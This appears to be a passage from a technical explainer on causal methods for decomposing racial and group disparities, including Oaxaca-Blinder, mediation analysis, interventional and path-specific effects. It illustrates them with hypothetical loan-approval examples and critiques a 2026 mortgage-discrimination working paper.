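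Once the grade is in the regression, payment history no longer predicts his decision, so its coefficient is zero. Gelbach's method therefore attributes all 12 points to the grade, although 6 come from the difference in payment histories and 6 from the model marking down group B.

Entering the controls in the order they arose would recover this split. Cross and Buccola (2024) recommend this ordering in *Treatment effects without multicollinearity*. They replace each variable with the part of it that earlier variables do not predict, so an early variable's coefficient includes its effect through later ones. In the example, a clean history raises the chance of approval by 30 points, all of it through the grade, and 0.30 × 0.20 gives the 6 points. The method assumes linear effects and no unmeasured common causes, and it can't separate variables that arise at the same time. It also does not show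 whether the difference in payment histories was itself fair.

### Huber's objection

In *Causal Pitfalls in the Decomposition of Wage Gaps* (2015), the economist Martin Huber argued that these decompositions usually have no causal meaning. Sex and ethnicity are fixed at birth, whereas education, occupation and experience come later and may depend on them. An analyst who reads the explained part as the effect of group membership through these later characteristics, and the unexplained part as its direct effect, treats the characteristics as mediators. That reading is valid only if, among other things, nothing unmeasured affects both a characteristic and pay.

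For example, ambition probably affects both education and pay. If women also face extra obstacles to getting a degree, education is a collider, like the lender's grade, and comparing people with equal education mixes a difference in ambition into the "unexplained" part. Huber's point applies to both flexible and linear methods because the problem comes from which people the analyst compares.

The reviewer who judges strength fairly and never sees the grade is an extreme case. The total gap is zero, but Kitagawa's formula splits it into an explained part of 10.1 points and an unexplained part of −10.1 points. The grade has no effect on this reviewer's decisions, so neither part measures such an effect.

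Even when the common cause is measured, Jackson and VanderWeele warn against the standard Oaxaca-Blinder method if group membership also affects that cause. For example, being Black may affect the neighborhood where a man lives, which may in turn affect both his schooling and his wages. Leaving neighborhood out of the regression then confounds the effect of schooling, but including it in the usual way can also introduce bias.

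The decompositions remain valid as descriptions. *Decomposing mental health inequities*, a study of ethnic and gender gaps in the UK, presents the method as descriptive and assumes no causal order among the variables. It includes unobserved factors in the unexplained component, which is one reason that component is not a measure of discrimination.

### How far would the gap shrink?

Several researchers ask how far a gap would shrink if someone changed a particular factor, instead of asking what explains the gap. To answer this, they need to know how the factor affects the outcome, but they can do so without treating race or sex as a cause.

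Jackson and VanderWeele imagine giving Black men test scores drawn at random from white men's scores, while leaving their childhood circumstances unchanged. The wage gap would fall from 0.41 to 0.14. They distinguish this from a conventional mediation analysis, which would equalize scores only among men with similar childhoods. Poor Black children would then get the scores of poor white children, which are already low, and the part of the score gap that comes from poverty would remain.

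In this linear model, the reduction of 0.27 equals the amount that Gelbach's method attributes to test scores. To interpret this reduction as causal, Jackson and VanderWeele assume that nothing affects both test scores and wages once the analysis accounts for race, age and the measured childhood circumstances. They acknowledge that those measures left out parents' occupations, among other things. Their estimate of 0.14 is also imprecise, with a standard error of 0.10. The choice of factor matters too, since equalizing years of education instead of test scores would close only 27% of the gap.

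If grades were equalized, nothing would change in the case of the reviewer who never sees the grade, but an auditor would find this only if she had a measure of applicants' strength. In the case of the officer who follows the grade, equalizing grades would close the entire 12-point gap. The auditor would then know where to intervene, but not whether the original grades were justified.

*Causal decomposition of Black-white disparities in NIH's selection of proposals* (Prakash, Lee and Erosheva, 2026) applies this approach to an early step in NIH review, when panels choose which applications to discuss. Panels discussed only about half of the applications from 2014 to 2016, and the share discussed was 12.3 percentage points higher for white scientists than for Black scientists. Equalizing the reviewers' preliminary overall scores would reduce this gap to 0.1 points (interval −2.7 to 2.9), while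 equalizing career stage, degree type and institutional funding would barely change it.

This result is not very surprising, because the preliminary score largely determined which applications the panel discussed. Prakash and colleagues conclude that the NIH should look for the causes of the gap in scores. They report conflicting experimental evidence on those causes. Removing applicants' names halved the racial gap in scores in one experiment, but swapping the names on identical proposals made little or no difference in another.

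### Allowable covariates

An auditor who wants to equalize grades must decide whether equally creditworthy applicants should get equal grades or whether the two groups should get the same grades overall. Jackson (2019), in *Meaningful causal decompositions in health equity research*, makes this choice explicit by sorting covariates by moral role. An outcome-allowable covariate is a fair reason for a difference in the final outcome, so the analyst removes its contribution before measuring the gap. A target-allowable covariate is a fair reason for a difference in the factor the analyst wants to equalize. The analyst uses non-allowable covariates only to adjust for confounding.

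In Jackson's example, doctors decide whether to intensify treatment for high blood pressure. Age and sex are allowable for both purposes. Blood pressure and diabetes are allowable in the treatment decision because doctors should respond to medical need. Education and private insurance are not allowable in that decision.

In the example with payment histories, suppose payment history is target-allowable. B applicants would then get the grades that A applicants with the same history h get, and group B's approval rate would be:

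Σ<sub>h</sub> P(h | B) × Σ<sub>g</sub> P(g | A, h) × P(Y = 1 | B, g, h)

This comes to 53%, against 59% for group A. Other choices give other results, from identical data:

| Role of payment history | Gap before | Gap after equalizing grades |
|---|---|---|
| Non-allowable | 12 | 0 |
| Target-allowable only | 12 | 6 |
| Outcome- and target-allowable | 6 | 0 |

If analysts don't decide which covariates are allowable, their method determines it by default. Jackson shows that the linear Oaxaca-Blinder method treats every covariate as non-allowable. A common variant that reweights the data treats them all as target-allowable, and the usual estimators of natural effects treat them all as allowable for both purposes. None of these defaults fits the blood pressure example.

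The right choice of what to adjust for can also depend on the purpose. Jackson notes that if a regulator ranked clinics by their racial gaps without adjusting for patients' other illnesses, clinics might start to avoid the sickest patients.

Jackson's formulas require only that the factor being equalized doesn't affect the allowable covariates. An auditor studying the loan officer's decisions could therefore meet this requirement while treating the lender's own grade as allowable. She would have to defend that choice on non-mathematical grounds.

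### Gap-closing estimands

In *The Gap-Closing Estimand*, the sociologist Ian Lundberg (2024) similarly defines the quantity of interest as the gap that would remain if an intervention assigned some treatment, such as access to college, by a stated rule. Race defines the groups, and the intervention changes only the treatment.

How much of the gap remains depends on the rule used to equalize grades. Suppose the officer approves 80% of High applicants in A but only 70% in B, and 20% of Low applicants in both, with the grades from the first example. The gap is 15.5 percentage points. It would be 10 points if everyone got a High, and 5 if a lottery gave a High to half of each group. If everyone got a Low, the gap would be zero, but that would hardly be a reform, because only 20% of each group would be approved.

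In a later article on segregation, Lundberg (2025) therefore makes defining an equitable assignment the first step. Lundberg also limits the interpretation to changes for individuals within society as it is. If a lender gave everyone a High grade, the officer would soon stop relying on the grade, and the estimate would no longer apply.

Yu and Elwert (2023), in *Nonparametric Causal Decomposition of Group Disparities*, divide the gap into four parts. Let D be 1 for a High grade and 0 for a Low one, P the share of a group with a High, Y⁰ the outcome a person would have with a Low, and τ the effect on that person of getting a High instead. Then the gap is the sum of:

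- baseline: E<sub>A</sub>(Y⁰) − E<sub>B</sub>(Y⁰)
- prevalence: E<sub>B</sub>(τ) × (P<sub>A</sub> − P<sub>B</sub>)
- effect: P<sub>A</sub> × [E<sub>A</sub>(τ) − E<sub>B</sub>(τ)]
- selection: Cov<sub>A</sub>(D, τ) − Cov<sub>B</sub>(D, τ)

For the officer with the 15.5-point gap, the baseline part is zero. The prevalence part is 0.50 × 0.20, or 10 points, because fewer B applicants get a High. The effect part is 0.55 × 0.10, or 5.5 points, because a High helps B applicants less. The selection part is zero if the grade helps everyone in a group equally.

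Earlier decompositions had no selection part. Suppose half of each group gets a High grade, and a High raises the chance of approval by 60 points for half of the applicants in each group and does nothing for the rest. If the model gives group A's Highs to the people they help and group B's at random, the grades raise A's approval rate by 30 points and B's by 15. The 15-point difference comes from selection, because the groups have equal shares of High grades and equal average effects.

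Yu and Elwert criticize Jackson and VanderWeele's random draws for changing two things at once. The draws equalize the share of each group that gets the treatment, but they also randomize who gets it within the disadvantaged group. If the treatment had been going to the people in that group who benefit most, the draws would make the group worse off even if the shares were already equal.

Their own method makes no assumption about the shape of the effects. It does assume that, among people in the same group with the same recorded characteristics, who gets the treatment is unrelated to what their outcomes would be, and that each person could have received either value. An auditor may find it hard to satisfy both conditions when software assigns the grade. If she records every input to the model, people with the same inputs always get the same grade, so none of them could have received a different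 one. If she leaves some inputs out, they may confound the comparison.

### Versions for machine learning

In *Quantifying explainable discrimination and removing illegal discrimination in automated decision making* (2013), Kamiran, Žliobaitė and Calders subtract an "explainable" part from the total gap. As Žliobaitė presents the formula, for an explanatory variable z it is:

explainable part = Σ<sub>z</sub> p*(z) × [P(z | A) − P(z | B)]

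Here p*(z) is the approval rate that people with value z should have. The researchers recommend setting it to the average of the two groups' rates for that value, which makes the explainable part identical to Kitagawa's first sum.

In *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2021), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed conditional demographic disparity as a standard statistic for discrimination cases in Europe. Within each stratum, the auditor subtracts group B's share of the approved applicants from its share of the rejected ones. Auditors often average the results into a single figure, weighting each stratum by its size. Courts and regulators still have to decide which strata are appropriate and whether a remaining disparity is justified.

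Both measures depend heavily on that decision. The table applies them to the three decision makers from the original loan example, in percentage points, with positive figures meaning a disadvantage for group B:

| | Officer follows the grade | Reviewer judges strength fairly | Reviewer penalizes strong B applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unexplained gap, given grade | 0 | −10.1 | −4.5 |
| Unexplained gap, given strength | 12 | 0 | 5 |
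| Conditional demographic disparity, given grade | 0 | −12.2 | −5.7 |
| Conditional demographic disparity, given strength | 13.5 | 0 | 9.8 |

When the analysis controls for the lender's own grade, neither measure detects bias in the process that disadvantages B through its grades. Both also show a bias in favor of B in the two cases where the reviewer is either fair or biased against B.

The consequences are worse if a developer also uses such a measure to correct the system. Suppose the developer automates the fair reviewer's decisions and adjusts them until the unexplained gap given the grade is zero. If everyone with the same grade gets the average of the two groups' rates, approvals go from 500 in each group to about 544 in A and 443 in B, even though the two groups are equally likely to repay.

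## How does causal mediation analysis separate direct from indirect effects?

Kitagawa's formula attributed 10.1 points to the lender's grade for the fair reviewer, who never looks at grades. Causal mediation analysis instead starts by defining direct and indirect effects in terms of what would have happened to each applicant under other conditions. The analyst then works out what she must assume to calculate those effects from data.

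The definitions use potential outcomes, the results that the same person would get under different conditions. Let G(A) be the grade the model would give an applicant as a member of group A, and G(B) the grade it would give the same applicant as a member of group B. Let Y(A, g) be the decision, 1 for approval, that the applicant would get as a member of A with grade g. The lender's records show only the grade and decision for the group the applicant really belongs to. (The notation takes for granted that group membership can be a cause, which some scholars dispute.)

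### Controlled and natural effects

For the controlled direct effect, the analyst imagines giving everyone the same grade g and changing only their group:

CDE(g) = E[Y(A, g) − Y(B, g)]

E is the average over applicants. The officer who follows the grade treats the two groups alike at each grade, so his controlled direct effect is zero at both grades. A controlled indirect effect is not defined, because fixing the grade can't block the direct path.

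Robins and Greenland (1992), in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, and later Pearl, in *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001), developed what are now called natural effects. These let grades vary from person to person as they normally would:

natural direct effect = E[Y(A, G(A)) − Y(B, G(A))]

natural indirect effect = E[Y(B, G(A)) − Y(B, G(B))]

The direct effect is the change in the approval rate when all applicants have the grades they would get as members of A and only the group the officer sees changes. He would approve 53% either way, so the effect is zero. The indirect effect is the change in the approval rate when the officer sees everyone as a member of B and their grades change from those they would get in B to those they would get in A. Approvals rise from 41% to 53%, so the effect is 12 points. The two effects always add up to the total effect.

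Like the zero gap within each grade, the zero direct effect clears the officer but doesn't show that the model's grades were fair. The 12 points measure only how much of the gap passes through the grade.

Pearl describes the natural direct effect as a literal translation of a legal test. In *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel* (1996), a federal appeals court asked whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race and everything else had been the same. If "everything else" includes a rating the employer wrote, the test covers only the employer's final decision, not the rating.

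The three effects can differ when the officer responds to the grade differently in each group. Take the officer with the 15.5-point gap, who approves 80% of High applicants in A but only 70% in B. His controlled direct effect is 10 points at High and zero at Low. The natural effects depend on whose grades the analyst holds fixed:

| Grades held fixed | Natural direct effect | Natural indirect effect |
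|---|---|---|
| Those applicants would get in A | 5.5 | 10 |
| Those applicants would get in B | 3.5 | 12 |

Each row adds up to the 15.5-point gap, and choosing between them is like choosing the reference group in an Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition. If the lender hid applicants' group from the officer, the remaining gap would be 10 points if he then treated everyone as he now treats B, and 12 points if he treated everyone as he now treats A. Schuler, Coffman and colleagues (2024), in *Practical challenges in mediation analysis*, pass on the advice to report both versions unless the research question favors one.

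### Interventional effects

Interventional effects replace each applicant's own grade with one from a lottery. Let R(A) be a grade drawn at random from those that applicants with the same recorded characteristics would get in group A, and R(B) the same for group B:

interventional direct effect = E[Y(A, R(A)) − Y(B, R(A))]

interventional indirect effect = E[Y(B, R(A)) − Y(B, R(B))]

For the officer who follows the grade, the direct effect is again zero and the indirect effect is again 12 points. If the lottery gave everyone A's mix of grades, he would approve 53% of applicants whether he saw them as A or B. If he saw everyone as B, replacing B's mix of grades with A's would raise the approval rate by 12 points.

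The lottery can change the answer when the decision also depends on something the auditor hasn't recorded. Suppose a reviewer approves 90% of strong applicants and 10% of weak ones, except that he approves only 70% of strong B applicants whose grade is Low. The total gap is 4 points. With the grades applicants would get in A, only 5% of all applicants are strong and have a Low. A lottery that ignores strength would put 22.5% of applicants in that position, so it makes his prejudice look more important:

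| | Direct | Indirect | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural effects | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Interventional effects | 4.5 | 2 | 6.5 |

The interventional effects don't add up to the gap, and Schuler and colleagues note that they weren't designed to. They measure what would happen under a policy that changed the distribution of grades. In principle, a researcher could estimate them in an experiment that assigned grades by lottery, which isn't possible for the natural effects.

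### What the auditor has to assume

To get any of these effects from ordinary records, the auditor needs assumptions about what the records leave out. Put in terms of the loan example, Schuler and colleagues give the following list:

| Assumption | Controlled direct | Natural | Interventional |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unrecorded common cause of group and decision | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| No unrecorded common cause of grade and decision | Needed | Needed | Needed |
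| No unrecorded common cause of group and grade | | Needed | Needed |
| No common cause of grade and decision that group affects, even a recorded one | | Needed | |
| Overlap: people with the same recorded characteristics could be in either group and get any grade | Needed | Needed | Needed |

She must also assume consistency, meaning that a High grade has the same effect whether the model assigned it or someone imposed it.

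The fourth assumption is the hardest to defend in studies of inequality. Suppose group membership affects applicants' payment history, which affects both the grade and the officer's decision. Then the auditor can't generally calculate the natural effects, even with a perfect record of payment histories. According to *Causal mediation approaches for understanding pathways to inequalities and policy entry points*, research on health inequalities rarely meets this assumption, because social and economic circumstances affect almost everything else. The auditor can still estimate interventional effects, provided they record payment histories and adjust for them correctly.

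Natural effects also require a "cross-world" assumption. The term Y(B, G(A)) combines the decision an applicant would get as a member of B with the grade the same applicant would get as a member of A, and nobody is in both groups. The analyst therefore assumes that, among people with the same recorded characteristics C, the grade in one world is unrelated to the decision in the other:

Y(B, g) ⊥ G(A) | C

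The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) calls this assumption "fundamentally metaphysical", since no physical experiment can ensure that it holds.

The cross-world assumption can fail even when the assumption in the fourth row of the table holds, though analysts often treat the two as the same. Andrews and Didelez (2020) show this in *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis*, using an imaginary gene that slows people's walking only if they don't have knee surgery and harms their recovery only if they do. A lending version would be a model that rewards a long address history only in group A, followed by an officer who rewards it only in group B. Address history then affects both G(A) and Y(B, g), but a search for ordinary common causes would miss it because it doesn't affect both the grade and the decision within either group.

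Andrews and Didelez simulated violations of this assumption alone, in 327,680 settings based on the surgery example. For a yes-or-no outcome, the error in the natural direct effect never exceeded about 4 percentage points. An error of that size can still be large relative to the effect. In one of the worst cases, the true effect was −5.5 points, while the standard formula gave −1.7.

They also give bounds that don't require the cross-world assumption. For the officer who follows the grade, the natural direct effect could be anywhere between −22 and 18 points, even with unlimited data. His controlled direct effects are still zero, and they don't depend on that assumption either. An auditor who only wants to check the last step can therefore report the controlled direct effects without estimating the natural effects.

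### An unmeasured cause of the grade and the decision

If all the assumptions hold and there are no further characteristics to adjust for, one pair of formulas gives both the natural and the interventional effects:

direct = Σ<sub>g</sub> [P(Y = 1 | A, g) − P(Y = 1 | B, g)] × P(g | A)

indirect = Σ<sub>g</sub> P(Y = 1 | B, g) × [P(g | A) − P(g | B)]

This is the Oaxaca-Blinder arithmetic again, with group B's coefficients. Only the assumptions turn the result into an effect.

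In the fair reviewer example, the second assumption in the table fails because applicants' unrecorded strength affects both their grade and the reviewer's decision. The true direct and indirect effects are all zero, but the formulas give a direct effect of −8.8 points, as if he favored B, and an indirect effect of 8.8 points, as if the grade put B at a disadvantage.

Choosing interventional effects doesn't solve this. *How Much Chronic Disease Out-of-Pocket Expenditure Runs Through Pain?*, a 2026 study of medical spending in Korea, lacked data on likely common causes such as disease severity. It describes the advantage of interventional effects in that situation as "one of definition rather than of identification".

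In the simplest sensitivity analysis for these effects, the unmeasured cause is something an applicant either has or lacks, and it changes the chance of approval by the same amount in both groups and at both grades. The error in the direct effect is then:

error = (effect of the cause on approval) × (average difference between the groups, at equal grades, in how many people have it)

The fair reviewer is 80 percentage points more likely to approve strong applicants than weak ones. Among applicants with the same grade, the share who are strong is 11 percentage points lower in A than in B, averaged over A's mix of grades. Multiplying 0.80 by −0.11 gives the error of −8.8 percentage points.

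An auditor who doesn't know these two numbers can try a range of values. For the reviewer who penalizes strong B applicants, the formula gives a direct effect of −2.7 points. If a missing factor raised the chance of approval by 50 points, it would need to be only 5.4 points less common in A than in B, at equal grades, for the true effect to be zero.

Other sensitivity analyses cover other assumptions. *Sensitivity analysis for direct and indirect effects* (VanderWeele and Chiba, 2014) provides one for common causes that the exposure itself affects, such as the payment history above. Few researchers use any of these methods. Schuler and colleagues cite two reviews of published mediation studies, and fewer than 5% of the studies in each review included a sensitivity analysis.

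### Re-running the model

Observing natural effects directly requires testing the same people under both conditions, which Pearl notes is rarely feasible, but it can be when the mediator is a model's output. An auditor with access can run the lender's model on a B applicant's file, change the inputs that reveal the applicant's group, such as the zip code, and run it again. As long as the first run doesn't change the model, she gets both grades for the same file. If the model's output varies at random, she can run each version of the file many times.

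Suppose she does this for the 1,000 applications from group B, and the number of High grades rises from 350 to 550. If the lender's last step is also software, she can feed it the new grades and count the approvals. If that software approves at the officer's rates, approvals would rise from 410 to 530, and she would have measured the 12-point effect directly. She no longer needs the cross-world assumption, or the assumption that nothing unrecorded affects both grade and decision, because she changed the grade herself and left the rest of the file unchanged.

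She can also change the zip code in the model's copy of the file while leaving it unchanged in the copy that goes to the next step. Andrews and Didelez describe "separable effects", which split an exposure into one component that acts only through the mediator and another that acts only by other routes. The split may be hard to make for a medical treatment, but the auditor can make it herself in software that passes separate files to each step.

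The auditor needs some of the assumptions again if a loan officer makes the final decision, because she knows what grade he would have seen but not how he would have responded. Some lenders may also let officers override the grade, so the model's output may not be the final grade. To learn how officers respond, she could give them copies of files with randomly assigned grades and group cues. *Causal mediation analysis for stochastic interventions* (Díaz and Hejazi, 2019) shows that an experiment that randomizes both exposure and mediator is enough to identify its version of the direct effect. However, officers may behave differently in an experiment. If she uses past decisions instead, she again has to assume that she has recorded everything that affects both the grade and the officer's decision.

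The lender may also not have logged every input the model used, such as a credit report that has since changed, or it may have updated the model. The auditor can check for these problems by re-running the original files unchanged and comparing the results with the recorded grades. If many differ, her altered runs don't show what the lender's system would have done at the time.

Re-running the model also can't show what caused its inputs. Changing an applicant's zip code shows how the model responds to zip codes, but not where the applicant would have lived if they had belonged to group A, or what they would have earned. If employers pay members of group B less, part of the gap in grades may come from the difference in income. To include that part in the estimate, the auditor needs a causal model of income, with the usual assumptions about unmeasured causes.

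### Mortgage denials in New York

In *Decomposing Discrimination*, a working paper from March 2026, Rajamanickam (2026) applies mediation analysis to real lending decisions and claims to need fewer assumptions. The study covers 89,465 applications for conventional home purchase mortgages in New York State in 2022. Lenders denied 17.0% of Black applicants and 9.5% of white applicants, a raw gap of 7.5 percentage points. The mediators were the ratio of debt to income, the ratio of the loan to the property's value, income and an estimated credit score. The analysis also adjusted for the neighborhood's income level and minority share.

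The main estimates come from a random sample of 30,000 applications:

| | Percentage points | 95% interval | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total effect | 7.9 | | 100% |
| Interventional indirect effect, through the financial mediators | 6.1 | 4.1 to 8.0 | 77% |
| Interventional direct effect | 1.9 | 0.1 to 3.6 | 23% |

Rajamanickam calls the 1.9 points a conservative lower bound on direct discrimination. Rajamanickam accepts that unmeasured factors such as inherited wealth may affect both an applicant's finances and the lender's decision, but argues that interventional effects allow for this. The analysis assumes that race is unrelated to the potential decisions and potential mediators given the neighborhood data W, and that every kind of neighborhood has both Black and white applicants.

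The proof goes wrong where it replaces a potential outcome with an observed average. With a for race and m for the financial mediators, it states:

E[Y(a, m) | W] = E[Y(a, m) | A = a, W] = E[Y | A = a, M = m, W]

The first equality follows from the assumptions. The proof cites consistency and overlap for the second, but consistency only shows that Y equals Y(a, m) for people who have mediator value m. To extend their average to everyone of race a, the analyst must assume that people with different finances would have been equally likely to be denied if their finances had been the same. An unmeasured common cause of finances and denial generally makes this assumption false.

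The fair reviewer is a counterexample. Group is unrelated to strength among all applicants, so it is also unrelated to the potential grades and potential decisions. Both groups are present, so all of the paper's assumptions hold. Yet the paper's formulas give a direct effect of 8.8 points in favor of B and an indirect effect of 8.8 points against B, when the true effects are both zero.

The standard conditions also contradict the claim. Schuler and colleagues write that interventional effects require that the mediator and outcome have no unmeasured common causes. *Does Adjusting for Causal Intermediate Confounders Resolve the Perinatal Crossover Paradox?* states the same condition for the formula that Rajamanickam uses. Rajamanickam credits the more permissive approach to Díaz and Hejazi, but Díaz and Hejazi write that they require all such causes to be measured, and their diagram shows the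 collider that causes bias when one is not.

The confusion may come from the term "treatment-induced confounding", which the paper applies to any unmeasured cause of both finances and denial. The term usually means a common cause that the exposure affects. Interventional effects help with such causes only if the analyst has measured them.

Rajamanickam argues that the interventional direct effect is a lower bound on the natural direct effect if worse finances never reduce anyone's chance of denial. The reviewer who is harder on strong B applicants with a Low grade is a counterexample. He meets the condition, because a worse grade never helps anyone, but his interventional direct effect is 4.5 points and his natural direct effect is 1 point. The paper's proof relies on Jensen's inequality, which requires a convex or concave function, but the paper assumes only that the function never decreases.

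The credit score is also a weak point in the data. The file had no scores, so Rajamanickam estimated them from the interest rates on approved loans and from lenders' stated reasons for denying the others. Lenders produced both, so the estimated score is a system-generated variable. If lenders charged Black borrowers higher rates than equally creditworthy white borrowers, the Black borrowers' estimated scores would be too low, and the analysis could count the resulting difference as financial. For denied applicants, the score depends on the decision it is supposed to explain.

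Rajamanickam treats the error in the scores as random noise that probably makes the indirect effect too small. Since the direct and indirect effects add up to the total, the direct effect would then probably be too large, which undercuts the claim that 1.9 points is a lower bound. But the error depends on lenders' decisions, so nobody can be sure which way it biases the estimates.

The paper's sensitivity analysis gives an E-value of 1.68, meaning that an unmeasured factor would need a risk ratio of at least 1.68 with both race and denial to remove the direct effect. By the same formula, a ratio of about 1.1 would bring the lower end of the interval to zero, taking the white denial rate as the baseline. The analysis covers only common causes of race and denial, not the common causes of finances and denial that the paper says are present.

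The 1.9 points are therefore best read as a conditional disparity. Among applicants with similar recorded finances and neighborhoods, lenders denied Black applicants somewhat more often, though the interval reaches almost to zero. Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, using actual credit scores, found a similar unexplained gap of 1 to 2 points. Some of the 1.9 points could come from legitimate factors missing from the analysis, such as savings or job history. The 6.1 points could also include some discrimination, because of the estimated credit scores or collider bias.

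This affects Rajamanickam's legal conclusions, which equate the direct effect with disparate treatment and the indirect effect with disparate impact under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Plečko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, also connect disparate treatment with direct effects, but they stress that statistical measures alone can't distinguish between causal mechanisms, however much data an analyst has. A lender's higher denial rate after controlling for four financial measures therefore isn't proof of disparate treatment. The CFPB also no longer accepts disparate-impact claims under the Act.

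## Which causal paths count as unfair, and who decides?

Mediation analysis separates the effect that bypasses the grade from the effect that passes through it, but the latter can be partly fair and partly unfair. Members of group B may get lower grades partly because they have worse payment histories and partly because the model lowers grades for the zip codes where they live. To tell these apart, an auditor needs path-specific effects, the parts of an effect that run along chosen causal paths.

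### Effects along chosen routes

Take the lender whose applicants have a clean payment history in 70% of cases in A and 50% in B. The officer follows the grade, and the gap in approvals is 12 points. Suppose the model marks B down only through zip codes:

group → payment history → grade → approval

group → zip code → grade → approval

For the effect along the second route, the auditor imagines that B's applicants keep their own payment histories but have A's zip codes. (She assumes that zip code and payment history are unrelated within each group.) The model would then grade them like A's applicants with the same histories. As calculated earlier, this would raise their approval rate from 47% to 53%, so six points of the gap run through zip code and the other six through payment history. If Y(h, z) is the decision an applicant would get with history h and zip code z, the zip code effect is:

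E[Y(H(B), Z(A)) − Y(H(B), Z(B))]

Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, worked out when an analyst can calculate such effects. Suppose the officer also looks at payment histories himself, and the auditor wants only the effect that runs through payment history and then the grade. She has to imagine that the model receives the history an applicant would have had in A, while the officer sees the history the same applicant would have had in B. Avin and colleagues call a variable like payment history a "recanting witness" because it has to take a different value on each path.

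A small example shows why this is a problem. Say that two thirds of applicants would have a clean history as members of A, and one third as members of B. The model gives a High to everyone with a clean history, and the officer approves anyone who has either a High or a clean history. At least two populations fit these facts:

| | Clean only as A | Clean only as B | Clean either way | Clean neither way |
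|---|---|---|---|---|
| First population | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Second population | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

In both populations, the approval rate is 67% for A and 33% for B. But if B's applicants kept their own histories and got the grades they would have had in A, the officer would approve all of them in the first population and 67% in the second. The path-specific effect is therefore 67 points in the first and 33 in the second. Even if an experiment could assign people to groups, we would not learn which population is real, because nobody can see the same applicant's history in both groups. Avin and colleagues use a pair of models like this in their proof.

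Their rule is that the effect can't be calculated when the chosen and excluded routes share a first stretch before dividing at a later variable. If the routes divide at the protected attribute itself, controlled experiments are enough to calculate the effect, provided that the variables have no unrecorded common causes. The auditor can therefore separate the zip code route from every route through payment history, but she generally can't divide the payment history effect between the model and the officer, though linear causal models are an exception.

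### Labelling the routes

Once the auditor has drawn the causal paths, someone has to decide which are acceptable. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) offers two ways to do this. The first uses resolving variables, which the protected attribute influences in a way we accept as non-discriminatory. The paper's example is graduate admissions at Berkeley, where women were admitted at a lower rate than men overall. Women had applied to more competitive departments, and after adjustment for department their admission rate was slightly higher than men's. If department choice is a resolving variable, the path through it is acceptable. Kilbertus and colleagues call this the skeptic's viewpoint, because every path from the protected attribute to the decision is suspect unless it passes through a resolving variable.

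The "benevolent" viewpoint presumes the opposite and allows every causal path except those that pass through a proxy, such as a name or zip code. Removing the proxy from the model's inputs may not be enough to block those paths. Suppose a better zip code raises people's savings by half a unit through the value of their homes, and the score adds two points per unit of savings. Zip code then adds one point to the score even when it isn't an input, and the lender would have to include it with a weight of −1 to cancel this. Two people with equal savings would then get different scores because of where they live, and an auditor who examined only the inputs might mistake this for discrimination.

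Different causal diagrams can fit the same data, so the auditor has to defend her diagram as well as her labels. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that no criterion based only on the joint distribution of the data can determine, in general, whether a predictor has an unresolved route.

Nabi and Shpitser (2017), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, define discrimination as a path-specific effect along disallowed routes and call the choice of routes a "domain specific issue". For example, the route from gender through a physical fitness test to hiring may be fair for construction workers but unfair for accountants. A data scientist who labels a route acceptable is making the judgment a court would make in an American employment case, but without hearing the other side.

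Nabi and Shpitser also use the labels to build a fairer model. Among the probability distributions that keep the unfair effect within a chosen tolerance, they find the one closest to the real distribution and make predictions from this "fair world". But applicants come from the real world, so the method averages over the variables on the unfair paths instead of using each applicant's own values. The follow-up *Optimal Training of Fair Predictive Models* (2019) also discusses this difficulty. If the data don't determine the unfair effect, Nabi and Shpitser prefer no correction to an improper one.

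### Splitting a grade

If the auditor labels the lender's grade a resolving variable, both routes in the first example become acceptable, and none of the 12 points count as unfair. Like controlling for the grade, labeling it this way hides any unfairness in how the lender sets it, so the auditor should label the factors that determine the grade instead. If payment history is resolving and zip code is not, 6 of the 12 points still count as unfair.

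Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, give a method that can make this split for each applicant. It corrects a variable that lies on an unfair route and keeps the rest of the information in it. Suppose the lender's score follows:

score = 50 + 10 × (clean history) − 6 × (member of B) + individual part

The individual part covers everything else about the applicant. A member of B with a clean history and a score of 58 has an individual part of 4, since the first three terms add up to 54. Removing the 6-point penalty gives a corrected score of 64. As Chiappa and Gillam point out, Nabi and Shpitser's averaging would discard the 4 points, even though those points may reflect something relevant, such as a steady income.

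The correction is accurate only if the estimate of the penalty is accurate. If members of B also have lower savings, and the auditor has no record of savings, some of the 6 points may be a legitimate difference. She needs evidence on repayment to find out. Applying the correction is harder for a lender than measuring it is for an auditor, because the lender would have to use each applicant's group in its decisions, which American lenders generally avoid.

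### How much difference does business necessity excuse?

Plečko and Bareinboim simplify the diagram into the standard fairness model. The auditor sorts variables into the protected attribute, the outcome, mediators that the attribute may affect, and confounders that it doesn't affect. She doesn't have to say how the mediators affect each other. But this puts payment history, zip code and grade in one group, so she needs a more detailed diagram to split the grade.

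An earlier formula by Zhang and Bareinboim divides the total disparity in this model into three parts. With W for the mediators, and each probability taken among the members of the group after the bar:

direct = P(Y(A, W(B)) = 1 | B) − P(Y(B) = 1 | B)

indirect = P(Y(A) = 1 | B) − P(Y(A, W(B)) = 1 | B)

spurious = P(Y(A) = 1 | A) − P(Y(A) = 1 | B)

The third part comes from confounders. It can hide a large direct effect, as an example from Nabi and Shpitser illustrates. Some American states forbid discrimination based on past convictions. In the example, 99% of men and 1% of women have a conviction, and an employer hires at these rates:

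| | Conviction | No conviction |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 6% | 20% |
| Women | 1% | 5% |

Overall, the employer hires about 6.0% of people with convictions and 5.2% of people without, so he seems to slightly prefer people with convictions. If A is the group without convictions and B is the group with them, the formula gives a direct effect of 13.9 points against people with convictions and a spurious part of 14.7 points in their favor. The spurious part arises because nearly everyone with a conviction is a man, and the employer prefers men.

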